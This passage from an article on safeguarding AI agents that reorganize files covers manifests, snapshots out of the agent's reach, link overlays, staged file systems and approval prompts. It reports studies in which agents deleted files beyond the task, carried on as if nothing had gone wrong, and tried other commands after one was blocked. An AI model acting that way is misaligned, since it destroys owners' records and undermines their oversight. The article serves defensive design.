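manifest = for every file, folder and link:
           path, size, dates, permissions, link target, hash
save the manifest and a snapshot where the agent cannot change them
plan = for each file: leave it, add it to the overlay,
       move it (with a reason), or "unsure"
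stop unless the owner approves this exact plan
build the overlay
for each approved move from old to new:
    if the file is fixed or has changed, if something is already at new,
    or if either path leads outside the folder: skip it and report
    otherwise: log both paths, move the file, check its hash,
    and attach its old name and path
compare everything with the manifest and report the exceptions
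```

The opening question matters because "tidy this up" often means something narrower, such as "I can never find my receipts at tax time". The owner should also check the list of fixed files, especially for anything under a legal hold.

The agent can borrow a manifest format from digital archives. *BagIt* (Kunze, 2018) describes a way to package files together with their metadata, which is kept in separate files so that software can handle the package without interpreting its contents. According to Dublin Core's *BagIt File Packaging Format*, the package includes a list of filenames and checksums (hashes used to detect changes). For a reorganization, the manifest also needs to record dates, permissions and empty folders.

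The snapshot is useful only if the agent can't reach it. A lock on the backup folder is weak protection, because an agent running under the owner's account can usually remove the lock. An external drive that the designer unplugs before the reorganization starts is much safer.

fialr, the file-organizing program, enforces some of these steps. It refuses to run a plan that nobody has marked as reviewed, and it has no option to override this. If a file's hash changes during a move, the program puts the file back and stops the whole job. It also saves its progress, every 50 files in the example settings, so it can resume after a crash without repeating moves.

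A long plan should separate the doubtful moves from the likely ones and list the doubtful ones first, because the owner's time is better spent on them. Suen and colleagues report that in Dropbox's outside test, people accepted 61% of all suggestions shown, but 94% of those that a simple name-matching rule had given its highest confidence ratings.

### `Studio` before and after

Suppose the designer answers the agent's question by saying, "I want everything for my 2025 tax return in one place, and I keep opening the draft contract when I want the signed one." There is no sign of a dispute.

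The agent marks five of the six files as fixed because the contract is signed, the email records the client's approval, and the tax return relies on the invoice, the receipt and the mileage log. An overlay can bring the tax files together, but it would leave the draft contract next to the signed one, where the designer could open it by mistake. The agent therefore proposes moving only the draft, into a subfolder of `Packaging`. Paths in the table start from `Studio/`.

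| Original path | Path afterwards | Link in the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf` | Same | `_Views/Tax 2025/Paper, scanned 2025-03-14.pdf` |
| `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/contract_v2_final.docx` | `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/Drafts/contract_v2_final.docx` | None |
| `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/contract_signed.pdf` | Same | `_Views/Contracts/Lindqvist, signed.pdf` |
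| `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/RE colour change.eml` | Same | None |
| `Accounts/2025/mileage_2025.xlsx` | Same | `_Views/Tax 2025/Mileage.xlsx` |
| `Accounts/2025/invoice_2025-017.pdf` | Same | `_Views/Tax 2025/Invoice 017, Lindqvist.pdf` |

The receipt's link has a descriptive name, and the word "scanned" in it shows that the date is the scan date. The file itself is still called `scan0042.pdf`, so the reference in the designer's accounts still works.

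These instructions restore the first arrangement:

```
delete the links in _Views without following them, then its empty folders
move Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/Drafts/contract_v2_final.docx
  to Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/contract_v2_final.docx
delete Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/Drafts if it is empty
reset the dates of Studio and Packaging from the manifest
```

The first line needs the words "without following them" because an agent that followed such pointers deleted 48,000 real files. The last line restores the folders' own modified dates.

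The agent can then write a short report that lists six files before and after, six matching hashes, one approved move, four new links, and one question about the receipt, whose printed date is illegible. By Ou and colleagues' measure, this arrangement keeps all 16 original relations among the six files, while the tidy-up by document type kept only 6.

### Links, tags and indexes

Overlays can break. A symbolic link stops working when someone moves or renames the original. A *hard link*, a second name for the same stored data, keeps working after a move but can't point to another disk. Some programs save a document by writing a new file and replacing the old one with it. The two names then lead to different versions, and the owner gets no warning.

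Links can also prevent an agent from undoing its edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind command skips symbolic and hard links and leaves their current contents in place. An agent should therefore use the overlay to find a file but edit the original through its real path.

Tags usually stay with a file when it moves. An index is a separate list, so it goes out of date, but it is the easiest of these to repair. If it includes each file's hash, a program can search for a missing file by its contents and update the path. This works well for a signed contract but not for a mileage log that the designer has edited since the hash was recorded, and it can't tell two identical copies apart.

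The best approach is probably to treat the links as disposable. A program can rebuild them from the index whenever files move, as long as nothing important is stored only in the links. If the designer confirms that the paper was for the bakery's job, a note saying so belongs in the index, with a copy in the client's folder.

A greater danger is that someone mistakes the links for copies and deletes the "old" folders to save space. A short note inside `_Views` can explain what it contains. In Google Drive, shortcuts can serve as the overlay. But Google says Gemini's suggested moves can include shortcuts, so a later cleanup could rearrange the overlay too.

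### What undo features cover

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss and only 31% were easy to recover from. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Some agents had deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. Because these reports are complaints, they don't show how often agents misuse files, but they do show that people often have no working way to undo the damage.

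Built-in undo features are designed for editing code. Claude Code saves earlier versions of files it changes with its own editing tools, and normally keeps them for about 30 days. Anthropic warns that the feature doesn't track changes made by terminal commands, which coding agents normally use to move, rename and delete files. An owner could use it to undo an edit to the mileage log but not to restore the receipt's old folder. The checkpoints in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, don't cover files outside the working folder, and they disappear when the session ends.

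Git's version history goes further back. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that keeps a second Git history outside the project and updates it after every step that changes a file. Deleting the whole project wouldn't delete this history. But Git doesn't record file dates or empty folders, so a restored receipt would have its old contents but be dated the day it was restored. Zhong and colleagues add that Git misses files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large or sensitive ones.

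A full copy is the simplest snapshot. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Boyang Yan (2025) copied a folder of about 250 MB before running a command, which increased the time from 4.7 seconds to 6.5. The paper calls this an overhead of 14.5%, but its timings imply 39%. *RippleCP* (2026) measured compressed archives, which take less space. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters before a single tidy-up, but it adds up if the agent takes a snapshot before every step.

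*Copy-on-write* snapshots are much faster. They share stored data with the original files and use extra space only for later changes. Some disk formats, such as ZFS and Btrfs, have them built in, but restoring a whole disk also discards whatever the owner did after the snapshot. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which gives an agent its own branch of a folder and then either applies or discards the changes. Creating a branch takes the same time regardless of the folder's size. *DeltaBox* (2026) hides the remaining delay by taking snapshots while the agent waits for the AI model's next response.

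Restoring files also helps agents finish their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier state of both the files and the conversation. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the agent could rewind the conversation but not the files, the rate was 43.9%.

One of their examples closely resembles the problem with records. An agent had to leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it ran a program with the wrong setting, which replaced them with valid ones. Without rewind, the agent made new damaged files that produced the right errors but didn't match the originals. With rewind, it recovered the originals and kept its earlier repairs. Someone who tested only how the files behaved would have accepted the new damaged files, but checking them against a manifest of the originals' hashes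 would have revealed the difference.

### Changes that wait for approval

A *transaction* groups changes so that they take effect together or not at all. Zhong and colleagues apply this to agents with YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS puts the change in a separate staging area and adds a line to a journal. The agent sees the folder as if the change had happened, but the real files stay as they were. The owner then reads a list of the net changes, and only the owner can commit or discard them.

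YoloFS suits reorganizing files because it can stage a rename without copying the file. OverlayFS, an older way to stage changes on Linux, copies a file's whole contents to rename it. YoloFS also uses temporary names when two files swap places, which helps prevent files from overwriting one another when an agent renumbers a set of notes.

| Approach | What it can restore | Measured cost | Main gap |
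|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy (Boyang Yan) | The whole folder | 1.8 seconds for 250 MB | Needs as much space again |
| Compressed archive (*RippleCP*) | Most files in the folder | 4.4 seconds to save, 9.7 to restore; 14 MB on average | Leaves out Git's history and some temporary folders |
| BranchFS (Wang and Zheng) | The folder as it was before the branch | Under 0.35 milliseconds to create a branch; under 1 to apply a small change | Slow file access |
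| YoloFS (Zhong and colleagues) | Any file the agent changed, back to any command | Reading and writing within 2% of normal speed; 3.5 extra seconds to commit over 100,000 files | Linux only |

Zhong and colleagues, whose own system competes with BranchFS, found that BranchFS wrote a large file 85% more slowly than an ordinary disk format.

They also tested whether agents notice damage when they can see which files changed. In 11 tasks, a routine command did something destructive that its name didn't suggest, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of them. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task. For example, one script copied a source folder elsewhere and deleted the original. Claude noted this but took it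 for normal behaviour.

A bad tidy-up would probably look more like those three. An agent has no reason to treat "renamed `scan0042.pdf`, moved to `Receipts/2025`" as a problem, because the owner asked it to move files. Staging leaves the real folder untouched while the designer decides, but the designer still has to notice the problem.

Staging files doesn't help with effects outside the file system. *Atomix* (2026) handles these by sorting an agent's actions according to whether software can reverse them, delay them or neither. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the whole task is approved. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until the system has checked them. Moving a contract into a shared Google Drive folder should also be treated as irreversible if another client can open that folder, because the client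 may already have read the contract before the designer moves it back.

A transaction also ends when the owner commits it, but the designer may not notice the receipt is missing until an audit two years later. The manifest and the list of old paths therefore need to last much longer than the staged changes.

### One plan instead of many prompts

The procedure includes only one approval request because people stop reading repeated ones. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax, a software blog, reports that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in an Anthropic test. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

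Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that they read plans more carefully. That is plausible, but users may also reject plans more often because plans need more correction.

The content of an approval request matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24% when the screen repeated the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, and 33% when it showed a plain log of the same facts. The study was too small to establish that the summary was better than the log.

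For the receipt, an ordinary prompt might read "Move `scan0042.pdf` to `Receipts/2025`?" A better one would read "This takes the receipt out of the Lindqvist packaging folder. Nothing in the file connects it to that job." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

Better prompts take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fuller screen, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. At that rate, approving 180 moves one by one would take about 100 minutes, so the agent should group similar moves and ask separately only about those that break up a folder.

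Standing rules, which might also save effort, did badly in a test reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026). None of the 113 participants were software professionals. Some of them set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked to do. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who reviewed each action individually. This is a good reason to keep deletion out of the procedure entirely, instead of having the agent ask each time.

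### Which safeguard catches which failure

| Failure | What prevents, reveals or repairs it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt leaves its job's folder | A plan that shows both folders; the list of old paths | Hashes and file counts |
| One file overwrites another with the same name | A move tool that refuses; a snapshot | A list of old and new paths |
| The agent deletes a draft or a duplicate | A file count against the manifest; a snapshot | Hashes of the remaining files |
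| An edit changes more than the owner asked | A comparison with the snapshot | A file count |
| A link leads outside the folder | A file layer that checks where each link leads before acting | A snapshot of that folder alone |
| The owner approves without reading | A ban on overwriting and deleting; a snapshot that outlasts the approval | The approval prompt; staging |
| A new name contains the wrong date | A note of where the date came from | Hashes and file counts |
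| A move in a cloud drive gives someone access | A comparison of the two folders' permissions | A local snapshot |
| The job stops halfway | A log entry before each move | A report written at the end |
| The agent changes the manifest | A copy that it can't reach | A manifest in the same folder |

YoloFS covers the whole disk, not just the project folder, and checks each file's real location, so a link to another folder doesn't get around the owner's rules. Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded in 99% of 112 routine tasks, many of which involved links or files outside the project. It interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS.

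### What to leave to the model

Some of these safeguards depend on the AI model's judgement, and others should work however the model behaves. Only the model can notice that a document looks like a record, ask what it is for, or flag when it is unsure where something belongs. The file layer handles only names and bytes, so it can't distinguish a receipt that proves an expense from a scanned takeaway menu.

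The file layer should enforce the bans on deleting, overwriting and leaving the folder, because instructions to a model aren't reliable enough. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory during a long session. Blocking particular commands isn't enough either, because there are many ways to delete a file, and some agents tried another when the first was blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise reports that agents look for alternatives after a refusal, and that they sometimes go beyond the task even within the folders they're allowed to use.

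If the file layer enforces the bans, most of the model's mistakes can be undone. The model may still put the receipt in the wrong place, but the original file exists and the list of old paths shows where it was.

Few freelancers will install a research file system like YoloFS, even though it is free to download. A designer can get much of the same protection by giving the agent a copy of `Studio` that keeps the original dates, without connecting it to the real folder. The agent tidies the copy, and the designer compares it with the original. A simple program then applies only the approved moves to the real files.

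### How much care the files deserve

Much of what people keep isn't worth this effort. Nobody needs a legal-grade history of a Downloads folder full of installers, and an agent that treated every file as evidence would be slow and annoying. The effort should rise with the value of the files. Each row of the table adds to the one above it, except the last.

| Files | Examples | What the agent should do |
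|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | Installers, product manuals | Save a list of old paths, then move freely |
| Hard to replace | Family photos, lecture notes | Check that a backup works, get a plan approved and delete nothing |
| Kept as evidence | Contracts, receipts, clients' emails | Use an overlay instead of moves, and keep the full manifest and a snapshot out of the agent's reach |
| In a dispute or under record-keeping rules | Emails about unpaid extra work | Leave them out of the connected folder |

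The list of old paths is worth making even for files of little value. With dates and hashes, it takes roughly 250 bytes per file, or 2.5 MB for 10,000 files, and a program can make it without the owner's input.

Snapshots are harder to justify keeping for long periods. A copy-on-write snapshot takes almost no space after a tidy-up that only moves files, but it grows as the owner later edits or deletes files. It also preserves data that the owner may have to erase, and often the only way to remove one email from a read-only snapshot is to delete the whole snapshot. A reasonable compromise is to have each snapshot expire after a few months and keep the manifest for as long as the records.

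The agent also has to decide which row a file belongs in, and it will sometimes be wrong. The file's folder is often a better guide than its contents. When the agent is unsure, it can ask the owner one question about the whole folder and treat the files as evidence until they answer.
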